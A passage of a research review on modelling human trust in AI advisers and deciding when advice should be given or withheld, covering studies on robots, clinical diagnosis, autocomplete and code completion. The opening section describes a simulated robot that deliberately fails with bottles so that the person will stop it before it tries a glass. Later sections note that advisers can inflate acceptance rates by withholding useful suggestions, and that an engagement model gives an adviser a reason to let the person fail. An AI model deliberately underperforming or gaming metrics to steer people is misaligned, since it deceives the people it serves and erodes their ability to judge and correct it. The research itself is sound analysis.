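In a simulation without participants, the robot had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Letting it try is then worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, so the person should step in. The robot has to reach for every object eventually, so its best plan is to reach for the glass first, before any successes have made the person less likely to stop it.

The researchers then let the robot fail deliberately and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Under the new best policy, the robot reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, their trust is probably already low, so the robot doesn't need to reduce it. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles and then reaches for the glass, which the person is now more likely to take away from it.

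Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 in reward, while preventing an attempt at the glass saves 7.8. The failures are therefore worthwhile if they raise the chance that the person steps in by about 12 percentage points. With the original bottle reward of 1, they would have to raise it by about 38 points.

The average reward over 10,000 simulated runs was −1.36 for this policy and −1.65 for one that maximised trust. An adviser that treats trust as a goal can therefore do worse than one that sometimes reduces it. The researchers did not report the reward of a robot that maximised performance but could not fail on purpose, so the comparison does not show how much the deliberate failures contributed. The arm also could not speak. An adviser that can tell the person how often it drops glasses can correct excessive trust while losing less reward than it would by failing on purpose.

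Another approach is to plan routes that must meet set conditions on trust. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) planned routes for a self-driving car whose driver could take over at any time. The car had to visit three junctions in order without the driver's trust falling to the lowest of seven levels, and to arrive with at least a 50% probability that trust was at level 6 or 7. In a driving simulator with 21 people, 85% of drives on the planned routes met the requirements, compared with 77.5% on the shortest routes. The difference, about three drives in 40, is weak evidence that the planning helped.

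The drivers' behaviour also raised doubts about the model of trust. Watching the car handle the same incident several times did not always raise trust, and drivers whose trust had been low for a long time struggled to regain it. In a trust-POMDP, the next level of trust depends only on the current level and the latest events, so the model predicts the same recovery for someone whose trust fell a minute ago as for someone who has distrusted the car for half an hour.

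### Counting successes and failures

The drone experiment of Bhat and colleagues used a model that gives more weight to a long record. A person's trust follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, A and B, act as counts of good and bad experiences. Each success adds a fixed amount to A, each failure adds a fixed amount to B, and average trust is A/(A + B). A recommendation counts as a success if following it would have brought a higher immediate reward than refusing it, whether or not the person followed it.

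Suppose a person starts with A = 6 and B = 4, so that trust is 0.60. A success adds 1 to A and a failure adds 3 to B. Two successes raise trust to 0.67, and a failure then lowers it to 0.53. Trust returns to 0.67 after six more successes.

Each new success or failure changes trust less as the counts grow. With A = 80 and B = 40, trust is again 0.67, but a failure lowers it only to 0.65. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, trust settles at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 3) = 0.57, well below the adviser's accuracy, because each failure counts three times as much as a success.

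The model reproduces one pattern in the table-clearing data: failures reduce trust more when trust is high. It cannot reproduce lasting effects of order, since only the total numbers of successes and failures matter. Ten successes followed by two failures leave the same trust as two failures followed by ten successes. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues cite experiments in which early failures led to much lower trust than later ones.

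Bhat and colleagues fitted the starting counts and the two step sizes separately for each of their 45 participants, who rated their trust after every house. The typical error in predicting a rating was 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then divided the participants into three groups:

- "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that the model predicted well.
- "Disbelievers" had low trust that the model also predicted well.
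- "Oscillators" had trust that changed quickly and was hard to predict.

The groups were based on average trust and the model's prediction error, so the model performs poorly on oscillators partly because of how that group was defined. Before the experiment, disbelievers reported lower expectations of automation than both other groups, which suggests that a questionnaire could improve an adviser's starting belief about a person. These differences need confirmation because the study had 45 people across the three groups.

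### Changing how much evidence the person sees

An adviser can also influence acceptance by changing what it shows alongside a recommendation. Akash, McMahon and colleagues studied this in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), using a simulated robot that surveyed buildings and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time.

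The robot had three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only its finding and its recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had detected, and the highest also added seven thermal images of the building's interior.

One model has two hidden states, trust and workload, each either low or high. Whether a person accepts a recommendation is evidence of their trust, and their response time is evidence of their workload. The model was estimated from 196 online participants, who each searched 45 buildings. A person with high trust accepted 97.9% of recommendations, and a person with low trust refused 99.7%. About 87% of people started with high trust.

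At these rates, the trust state is almost the same as the person's latest answer, so it is useful for predicting the next answer but doubtful as a measure of attitude. A person who sees gunmen in the thermal images and refuses light armour would count as having low trust, even if they think well of the robot in general.

Refusal was also often the right choice. When the robot recommended light armour, there was a 30% chance of gunmen, so light armour added an average of 9 seconds (3 + 0.3 × 20), compared with 7 for heavy armour. Without further evidence, a person who knew the robot's accuracy should have worn heavy armour every time. The participants did not know its accuracy, but they were more ready to accept advice to wear heavy armour than light.

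High transparency usually made people more likely to switch from high to low trust, because the thermal images let them catch the robot's mistakes. It also made them take longer to respond. The researchers computed policies that choose the level of transparency from the robot's estimate of the person's trust and workload, weighting good decisions against speed. When the two had equal weight, the policy never showed the thermal images. When decisions had much more weight, it showed them to people who were very likely to have high trust.

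In two further experiments with 197 participants in total, always showing the images led to the best decisions, and showing less led to faster ones. The adaptive policies fell between the lowest and highest fixed levels on both decision quality and speed. Adapting to trust gave designers more intermediate options but did not remove this trade-off.

### Responding to very high or very low trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to report their trust, so they did not have to infer it. Each layperson answered 30 science questions, and each doctor made 30 diagnoses from written symptoms. For every problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their own. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that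 overstated its confidence. Laypeople alone were right 67% of the time and doctors 74%, so neither group would have gained much by always agreeing with the AI.

When doctors and the AI disagreed, trust made a large difference:

- Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower.
- Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

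These figures pool the answers of different doctors, so they may reflect lasting differences between trusting and sceptical doctors as well as changes in individual doctors' trust.

The researchers then had the AI add a short explanation supporting its answer when the person's trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. For each trust level, the table gives the range of effects across the tasks on problems where the person initially disagreed with the AI.

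| Intervention | Main error it targets | Change in that error | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Rejecting correct advice | 13–31% lower | 10–19% higher |
| Counter-explanation at high trust | Accepting wrong advice | 10–23% lower | 8–20% higher |

Always showing the same explanations worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none, possibly because they saw many convincing explanations for wrong answers. Using both interventions in one session led to the highest accuracy and the least misplaced reliance.

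Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. Making laypeople with high trust wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced misplaced reliance, even without an explanation. But telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before it answered did not help.

The approach also worked with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. At extreme levels of trust, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. People with low trust rejected 44% of its correct answers instead of 65%, and people with high trust accepted 42% of its wrong answers instead of 56%.

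Such an adviser would have to infer trust from the interaction if it did not ask for ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods, including the AI's accuracy over the last five problems and a running average of its successes and failures. On new participants, the best method's estimates correlated at 0.51 with reported trust, so they explained about a quarter of its variation. None of the methods reliably identified moments of very high or very low trust. Most used only the AI's performance. A trust-POMDP would also use the person's acceptances and refusals, which might improve the estimates.

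### A person who estimates the adviser's accuracy

The models so far describe trust as a psychological quantity that rises or falls with results. A person might instead treat the adviser's accuracy as an unknown number and estimate it from the results. If accuracy is constant and the person's initial belief is a Beta distribution, Bayes' rule adds exactly 1 to A for every success and 1 to B for every failure. In the earlier run, with A = 6 and B = 4, two successes and a failure would give an estimate of 8/13, or 62%, instead of 53%.

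A rational person would also use the estimate differently from the person in Bhat and colleagues' model, who refuses 38% of the advice when their trust is 0.62. Suppose a rational person chooses between two options, is right 60% of the time alone, and cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. They should accept every recommendation while their estimate of the adviser's accuracy is above 60% and none while it is below. Their acceptance can therefore change abruptly after one bad result, even though their estimate has barely changed.

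This calculation assumes that the person finds out whether each recommendation was right, as the participants in *Adjust for Trust* did. A doctor who sends a patient home without a biopsy may never learn whether the patient had the disease. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) studies what a person can learn when the person sees the outcomes of only some decisions.

In one model, a doctor forms an opinion on each patient and sees a machine's recommendation. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, and the doctor has a belief about which is true. The doctor performs a biopsy if the chance of disease, given the opinion and the recommendation, is high enough. The doctor finds out which was right, and updates the belief about the machine, only after a biopsy.

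Suppose one patient in ten has the disease. A better machine would detect 90% of cases and raise a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. A worse one would detect 60% and raise a false alarm for 30%. The doctor detects 75%, has a false alarm rate of 20%, and performs a biopsy if the chance of disease is at least 10%. A doctor who is confident that the machine is the better one follows it whenever it contradicts their own opinion, while a doctor who is confident that it is the worse one follows their own opinion.

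Suppose the machine is better and the doctor follows it. Among 100 patients, it recommends nine biopsies that find disease and nine that do not. Each biopsy that finds disease multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. One of each halves the odds, so the doctor loses confidence in the machine even though it is better. The machine also correctly clears 81 healthy patients, but these successes do not change the odds because no biopsy follows.

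Once confidence in the machine is low enough, the doctor goes back to following their own opinion. Some of the biopsies then show that the machine was right to disagree, and confidence recovers. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the disease is rare enough, this cycle never ends, and the doctor keeps overruling the machine from time to time even though the machine is better.

When the condition is common, the surgeon may settle on the wrong conclusion about the machine. Suppose 70% of patients need an operation, the surgeon operates only if the chance that a patient needs one is at least 70%, and the machine is the worse type. If the surgeon follows its advice, 42 of every 100 patients have an operation they need and nine have one they do not. Seeing 14 needed operations and three unneeded ones, which is the same ratio, multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by about 11.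 The 28 patients whom the machine wrongly cleared would be evidence against it, but the model assumes that the surgeon never hears what happened to them. A surgeon who starts out sceptical may still discover that the machine is the worse type.

Both failures depend on the assumption that the doctor applies Bayes' rule only to the cases they verify and draws no conclusions from the rest. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls this a verification bias. In the biopsy example, the better machine recommends a biopsy for 18% of patients and the worse one for 33%, so a doctor who knew these rates could tell the machines apart by counting recommendations, without performing any biopsies. The assumption is plausible for a busy doctor, but the paper does not test it on people.

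According to ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, people may keep overriding a better algorithm without having any inherent mistrust of machines. An adviser that interprets every refusal as low trust might try to become more persuasive, but following up a sample of untreated patients would do more to correct the doctor's belief.

### When the adviser's reliability changes

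A person's estimate of an adviser's quality can also become outdated, for example when a software update makes the adviser worse. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) models a software agent that receives suggestions of unknown and possibly changing quality. The agent has the role that a person has in this report's other models, so the paper describes how an ideal recipient of advice might behave.

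The suggester picks actions by softmax choice. Its quality is measured by a sharpness parameter λ, which runs from 0 (random) to 10 (nearly always the best action). The agent considers five possible values of λ and keeps a joint belief over λ and the hidden state of the world. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. A suggester with λ = 1 recommends them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, while one with λ = 0 recommends each a third of the time. If the agent knows what the actions are worth, a suggestion of the best action doubles the odds of λ = 1 against λ = 0, and a suggestion of the worst cuts those odds to about a quarter of what they were. If the agent is unsure of the state, a strange suggestion may mean either that the suggester is poor or that it has information the agent lacks.

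In a simulated chase, the agent scored −10.7 without suggestions. The table shows what happened when it received one at every step.

| Agent | Poor suggester (λ = 1) | Good suggester (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every suggestion | −13.7 | −3.3 |
| Knows λ | −8.0 | −2.8 |
| Infers λ | −8.0 | −2.8 |

An agent that had to infer the suggester's quality did as well as one that knew it. Even the poor suggester helped an agent that gave its suggestions the right weight, though following all of them was worse than having none.

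To allow for change, the agent can assume a 5% chance at each step that λ has jumped to another value. It then recovers much faster when a good suggester becomes a poor one. However, without new suggestions, its belief about λ returns almost to complete uncertainty within about 33 steps. An agent that assumes constant quality keeps what it has learned but takes much longer to detect a decline.

Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested agents that receive a suggestion only if they ask for one. In the chase, an agent that assumed constant quality soon stopped asking a random suggester, averaging one request every three games. In another task, where each request lost the agent 1 point, the agents that were uncertain about λ never asked, even when the suggester was excellent. They initially believed a suggestion was worth less than the point they would lose, and without asking they got no evidence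 to correct that belief. An adviser that starts with too low an estimate of acceptance gets stuck in the same way. An agent that began by assuming a good suggester, and had an excellent one, earned 11.8 points, compared with 10.2 for an agent working alone.

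## When should the adviser say nothing?

In the adherence-aware MDP, the best advice is never worse than silence, so the adviser has no reason to stay silent, even about decisions the person always gets right.

Most people would find constant advice tiresome. Some modellers represent this by subtracting a penalty for each recommendation, to reflect the time and effort of considering it. Others assume that unnecessary advice makes the person less likely to accept advice later.

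### A fixed cost for each recommendation

Chen and colleagues subtract a constant β from the reward whenever the adviser recommends something:

r_β(s,advice) = r(s,advice) − β if the adviser recommends an action,

r_β(s,advice) = r(s,advice) if it defers.

Here r(s,advice) is the average reward given how the person responds. The adviser pays β whether or not the person accepts.

In a single decision, if a person who refuses advice returns to the fallback policy, the adviser should say nothing when the acceptance probability times the possible improvement is less than β. Suppose a doctor's usual treatment is worth 5, the best treatment is worth 10 and β is 0.5. Advising a doctor who accepts 20% of the time adds 1 on average, so the adviser should speak. Advising one who accepts 5% of the time adds only 0.25, so the adviser should say nothing. It should also say nothing to a doctor who already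 chooses the best treatment.

For longer tasks, Chen and colleagues prove that the adviser speaks only where making a recommendation, and giving the best advice from then on, can gain at least β over leaving the person alone until the end. This gain is measured before subtracting any penalties. The adviser can always stay silent to the end and incur no penalty, so if it speaks, the result after penalties must be at least as good as staying silent. Those penalties include at least one β, so the gain before subtracting them must be at least β.

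The adviser should sometimes say nothing even when speaking would gain more than β, because one recommendation may be useless without another. Suppose the person in the two-step task accepts 90% of recommendations and β is 0.3. Advising them to go right twice raises the expected total from 0.5 to 0.86, a gain of 0.36. But the adviser has to speak at the first fork and, 90% of the time, again at the second, for an average total penalty of 0.57. It should therefore say nothing at the first fork. If the person did reach the second fork, the adviser should speak, because a recommendation there would gain 0.9 for a penalty of 0.3.

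Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it hard to choose β. They can instead set a limit of D recommendations per episode on average. The adviser then raises β, the penalty for each recommendation, until it meets that limit. Unlike UCB-AD, their learning method for this problem starts with no knowledge of the task or the fallback policy. After exploring once, it can compute near-optimal advice for every β and every D.

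They tried β = 0.3 in their version of Flappy Bird, where each star is worth 1. The course begins with a stretch of stars, continues with a stretch of walls and ends with both. The adviser was mostly silent in the star stretch when the simulated player was good at collecting stars, and in the wall stretch when the player was good at avoiding walls.

### Waiting for more information

An adviser may also do better by speaking later, when it knows more. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) study software that suggests the rest of a word while someone types. They measure reward in units of the time it takes to type one letter.

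Suppose a person has typed "th", and the word is equally likely to be "this" or "they". If typing a letter takes 1 unit of effort, looking at a suggestion takes 0.1 and reading it takes 0.4 per suggested letter. A correct suggestion saves two letters and takes 0.9 units to look at and read, for a net gain of 1.1, while a wrong one wastes 0.9. The average gain is 0.1, so an adviser that considers only the present moment makes a suggestion.

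After one more letter, however, the adviser knows the word and can complete it for a net gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it suggests a word now and is wrong, it can still complete the right one after the next letter, so suggesting now is worth 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × (−0.9 + 0.5) = 0.35, compared with 0.5 for waiting.

Planning ahead seldom matters for typing. When Chitnis and colleagues compared far-sighted and short-sighted advisers on 500 common words, the two disagreed in only about 2% of situations, even at the reading times that separated them most. In a study of nine people, looking at a suggestion took about 10 milliseconds if it matched what the person wanted and 50 if it did not, whatever its length. Such short delays leave little reason to wait. In simulations with real messages, planning ahead did not make typing faster than showing every suggestion above a fixed confidence level. A doctor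 needs far longer to consider a change of treatment than a typist needs to glance at a word, so waiting could matter more in medicine.

### When unnecessary advice lowers later acceptance

A driver who gets a needless collision warning in the same garage every evening may start to ignore warnings in general. Mark Steyvers and Lukas Mayer model this effect in *When not to help*. In their model, unnecessary advice lowers the person's engagement, θ, which is the chance that they accept the next piece of advice. There is no separate penalty for each recommendation. The adviser cannot observe θ, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

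Each decision arises in a familiar or an unfamiliar context. In the main simulations, the person alone is always right in familiar contexts and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The advice is always correct, so a person who accepts it is right, and one who ignores it decides alone. After each decision, θ changes as follows:

| What happened | New engagement |
|---|---|
| The adviser spoke, and the person would have been right anyway | θ(1 − η) |
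| The adviser spoke, and the person accepted and avoided a mistake | θ + η(1 − θ) |
| The adviser spoke, and the person ignored it and made a mistake | θ + η(1 − θ) |
| The adviser was silent, and the person was right | θ |
| The adviser was silent, and the person made a mistake | θ + η(1 − θ) |

The parameter η sets how fast engagement changes. Suppose η = 0.3 and the person starts at θ = 1. Three redundant recommendations in a familiar context lower θ to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. If the next decision is in an unfamiliar context, the person accepts advice with probability 0.34 and otherwise has a 30% chance of being right, so their overall chance of being right is 54%. If the adviser had stayed silent in the familiar context, θ would still be 1 and the person would certainly be right.

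Advice that prevents a mistake raises θ from 0.34 to 0.54, and a second such success raises it to 0.68. θ gets back above 0.9 only after six successes in a row. If the adviser speaks every time, average engagement moves towards the share of decisions that the person would get wrong alone. This share is 70% in unfamiliar contexts and zero in familiar ones.

One can estimate how many correct decisions are lost when a redundant recommendation reduces engagement. Suppose the adviser will speak in every round of a long unfamiliar stretch ahead. One redundant recommendation at θ = 1 lowers the chance of a correct decision by 21 percentage points in the first round of the stretch, 15 in the second and 10 in the third. Over the whole stretch, the loss is about 0.7 correct decisions. A second redundant recommendation loses a further 0.49, because θ has less room to fall. A constant β would not capture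 this difference.

The rule also gives the adviser a reason to let the person fail, since an unaided mistake raises engagement, but this reason is weak with these settings. In an unfamiliar context, silence leaves θ higher by an average of 0.09θ in the next round but lowers the chance of a correct decision now by 0.7θ.

Steyvers and Mayer illustrate the model with a run of 100 decisions in which the context changes every 20. The simulated person was right 77% of the time alone, 85% with an adviser that always spoke, and 91% with an adviser that planned ahead and stayed silent in familiar contexts.

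Their systematic comparison, separate from this run, shows smaller differences. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for some of the settings they tried. In most rows, including the first, the context has a 10% chance of changing at each step.

| Setting | Planned timing | Always advise | Never advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
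| Engagement changes quickly (η = 0.5) | 86.4% | 84.9% | 65.1% |
| Person alone is always wrong in unfamiliar contexts | 92.8% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
| Person alone is right 80% of the time in familiar contexts | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |

Planned silence helps most when engagement is slow to recover. It does not help in the last row, where the person makes enough mistakes in familiar contexts that the best policy is to advise every time.

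Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people. It assumes that people can tell whether they would have been right without the advice, which is hard once they have read the answer. The advice in the simulations is also always correct, so they omit another reason for silence, the risk of giving wrong advice.

Correct but unnecessary advice lowers acceptance in Steyvers and Mayer's model, whereas earlier trust models, such as Bhat and colleagues', count it as a success that raises trust. Chitnis and colleagues found no evidence that the number of earlier suggestions affected acceptance, but their study of nine people typing sentences was too small to settle the question.

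### Do people accept more advice when they get less of it?

Noti and Chen (2022) ran a much larger experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Each participant judged 50 real cases, giving an estimate before seeing any advice. Some then saw an algorithm's estimate and could change their own.

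The researchers used 6,250 earlier predictions by other people to train a program to decide when to show the algorithm's estimate. Each prediction was labelled according to whether the person or the algorithm had been closer to the truth. The program also had access to the participant's first answer, unlike the advisers in most of this report's models, which give advice before the person acts.

The table compares five groups. The score is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all predictions. The last column shows how often participants adopted the algorithm's exact estimate when it differed from their own.

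| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Whenever it was in fact closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The program showed the estimate in 37% of cases, and its choice to show or withhold it was correct 74% of the time. Participants who used the program scored significantly higher than those who always saw advice, but slightly lower than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80. If the program had always chosen correctly, people could have outscored the algorithm.

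Participants who saw advice in random cases adopted it more than twice as often as those who always saw it, but scored lower. Withholding advice may have made people more receptive to it, but this did not make up for the useful advice they missed. Within the random group, those who received less advice tended to accept a larger share of it (a correlation of −0.23), which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. They caution that other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in acceptance.

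The gain in score also came with a change in the kinds of mistakes participants made. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", participants with the program wrongly gave that label to 23% of defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% when advice was constant. But they missed 51% of those who broke their terms, compared with 42%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs needless detention against the harm that released defendants might do. The participants were not judges, who may respond differently.

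*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested the effect of silence separately from the quality of advice. The analysis covered 455 people, who each answered eight questions about personal finance. Every question had two good options and several poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI were right.

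One group had an AI that gave no advice on two of the middle four questions. Participants in this group read that the AI gave advice only when it judged that advice would help, but the researchers had chosen the two questions at random. The other group's AI always gave advice. On the last two questions, both groups' AIs recommended switching to a good option, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched.

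| Participants | Constant advice | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of silence differed significantly between self-perceived experts and others (p = 0.016), but the fall among the others was not significant on its own. For the self-perceived experts, silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance. On questions they had first answered wrongly, those with constant advice accepted 57% of it early in the session and 41% later, while those with selective advice accepted 61% early and 67% later. These four figures come from only 182 answers.

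The decline under constant advice resembles what Steyvers and Mayer's rule predicts for people who don't need help, since the advice was always correct. But in their model, only a person's actual mistakes matter. In the experiment, the effect of silence depended on how skilled people thought they were, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on people's actual accuracy.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to mental effort. Self-perceived experts reported less effort with selective advice (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale), while the others reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that this reduction in effort raised the experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a 15-point difference. They also found no evidence that scarce advice seemed more credible, which counts against one explanation of Noti and Chen's scarcity effect.

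The comparison may overstate the benefit of silence. When the selective AI gave no advice, the constant AI recommended a good option other than the one the participant might already have chosen, so people who had chosen well received a pointless suggestion to switch. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of replacing advice of little use with silence, but does not show that withholding useful advice would have the same effect.

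### Choosing where advice will help

Besides deciding how often to speak, the adviser has to choose the right cases. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, combine a person's acceptance probability with a cost of considering advice. Their method, TeamRules, learns a set of "if … then" rules that minimises the sum over past cases of

p × (1 if the final answer is wrong) + c × (1 if the advice contradicts the person).

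p is the estimated chance that the person would accept contradictory advice in that case, and c is the loss from considering it, relative to the loss from a wrong decision. The "final answer" is the adviser's recommendation or, if the adviser is silent, the person's own answer. Correcting a mistake gains p and loses c, so the adviser says nothing at c = 1. When c is lower, it speaks only if one of its rules applies and the person is at least 50% likely to accept.

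In simulated loan decisions with no cost for considering advice, whether silence helped depended on which advice people refused. One simulated person accepted advice only in cases where they tended to be inaccurate. A standard method that always gave advice lowered this person's error rate from 22.9% to 10.0%, and TeamRules lowered it to 11.1%. Another simulated person accepted advice only in cases where they were already accurate. The standard method raised this person's error rate from 22.0% to 41.2%, while TeamRules stayed silent and left it unchanged. The adviser knew exactly when each person would accept advice.

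The 50% cut-off suits tasks in which all mistakes are about equally serious. If a recommendation has a 30% chance of acceptance but could prevent a death, the adviser should still make it.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, avoid modelling acceptance altogether. They define the value of showing someone a piece of information as

value = (error rate without the information) − (error rate with it).

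This difference already reflects everything people do with the information, such as ignoring or misreading it. If the adviser can show the information in at most 30% of cases, the best policy is to choose the 30% with the highest values, leaving out any case with a negative value. Nobody can make the same decision both with and without the information, so the researchers estimate the two error rates from different people who judged the same cases. The resulting policy therefore suits an average person rather than any particular one.

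They first tested the method on existing records of human decisions. In a task where people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, always showing an AI's prediction lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Showing it in up to 30% of cases, chosen by the learned policy, raised accuracy to about 81%. A simpler policy that showed the prediction in the most uncertain cases never did better than showing nothing, because the AI's prediction doesn't always help with hard cases.

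Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 people in total, who each classified 20 emails or 20 noisy photographs. Either the policy decided when to show the AI's output, or the participants could request it. In both cases, the output was available for at most 6 or 14 of the 20 items. With photographs, accuracy was 80% when the policy decided and 77% when people did (p = 0.025). With emails, it was 82% and 83%, not a significant difference. The studies had no group that always or never saw the AI's output, so they compare two ways of choosing cases and do not measure the benefit of silence.

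The result for the emails may be partly because people were less willing to follow advice they had not asked for. Their answers matched the AI's prediction 85% of the time when the policy showed it and 96% when they had requested it. If everyone had followed the predictions that the policy showed, accuracy would have been 85%. An adviser that estimates acceptance from people who ask for help may therefore overestimate how often people will accept unrequested advice.

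### When to display code suggestions

A code editor with AI completion may offer suggestions many times an hour. It shows the suggested code in grey at the cursor, and the programmer either presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. Programmers refuse most of these suggestions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at ZoomInfo in which programmers accepted about a third. The paper proposes using a programmer's behaviour to decide whether to generate a suggestion at all.

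The code editor Cursor trains its suggestion model to show nothing when acceptance is unlikely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. This is the same as Chen and colleagues' penalised reward if an accepted suggestion is worth 1 and β is 0.25. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

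The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

An adviser can raise its acceptance rate by withholding useful suggestions. Suppose an editor shows 100 suggestions and the programmer accepts 30. If the editor shows only the ten safest, such as closing a bracket, and the programmer accepts nine, the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 90%, but the programmer loses 21 suggestions they would have used.

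Experiments at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, suggest that something similar happens on a smaller scale. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a filter that hides suggestions programmers will probably not accept. In three programming languages, the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33–48%, but the share of code that programmers entered through suggestions fell by 10–14%. None of these falls was statistically significant in groups of about 60 to 150 people. In a test with about 3,500 people, a different model decided whether to generate a suggestion at all. It raised the acceptance rate by 2.7% and lowered the share of code from suggestions by 2.4%, both statistically significant changes.

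Measuring the amount of accepted code corrects for suggestions that the editor withholds, but it can reward long suggestions that programmers later delete. De Moor and colleagues note that programmers often accept code first and check it later, and call for measuring productivity over a longer period.

A filter that predicts acceptance from a programmer's past behaviour could also keep withholding suggestions after they have improved. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) presents a method that predicts responses with 92% accuracy on data with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. One of its most important inputs is the share of earlier suggestions that the programmer accepted. A filter using this method could therefore show few suggestions this month to a programmer who rejected many poor ones last month, and it would then get little evidence to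 correct its prediction.

Withholding a suggestion also affects later ones. The JetBrains model that filters requests for suggestions blocked about 20% of those that reached it, but the number of suggestions generated per person fell by only 13.8%. A programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, and each further keystroke can trigger a new request. The researchers could not predict this effect from their tests on recorded data, which treated each suggestion as a separate event.

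## What changes when the person learns the task while being advised?

Most of the models so far hold the fallback policy fixed, but people usually get better at a task as they practise it and worse if they stop. An adviser that ignores this may take away practice the person will need later, and its estimates of the person will go out of date.

In an earlier example, an adviser was right 90% of the time, a person alone was right 60% of the time, and the person was right 75% of the time when they accepted half of the advice. Suppose that person is a doctor with two cases to decide. Working through the first case without advice raises the doctor's unaided accuracy to 80% for the second. If the doctor sees a recommendation before working through the first case, their unaided accuracy stays at 60%, even if they refuse the recommendation.

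Withholding advice on the first case loses 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. If the adviser will be unavailable for the second case, practice on the first case gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on the second. Withholding advice is therefore better if 0.2γ > 0.15, that is, if the discount factor γ is above 0.75.

If the adviser will still be available, practice adds only half as much, because the doctor will accept half of the advice anyway. A gain of 0.1 on the second case cannot make up for a loss of 0.15 on the first at any discount factor. But skill usually lasts for more than one case, and if the doctor stays at the higher level permanently, the total gain is 0.1γ/(1 − γ). Silence is then better if γ is above 0.6. An adviser that assumed a fixed fallback policy would put this gain at zero and always speak.

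A changing fallback policy also misleads an adviser that estimates acceptance from behaviour. Suppose a doctor accepts half of the advice and would choose the recommended drug half the time unaided. They then give that drug 75% of the time. With practice, their unaided rate rises to 80%, so they give the drug 90% of the time while still accepting half of the advice. An adviser that still assumes an unaided rate of 50% would conclude that the doctor accepts 80% of its advice. If the doctor's skill declined instead, the adviser would mistake this for growing distrust. If the adviser occasionally stayed silent, it would get fresh data on the fallback policy and the doctor would get some practice.

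A modeller can account for this learning by making the person's skill part of the state, but then needs a rule for how skill changes. In the example above, the doctor learns by deciding alone. People may also learn by following the adviser's recommendations, which can reverse the conclusion about the adviser's silence.

### Learning by following recommendations

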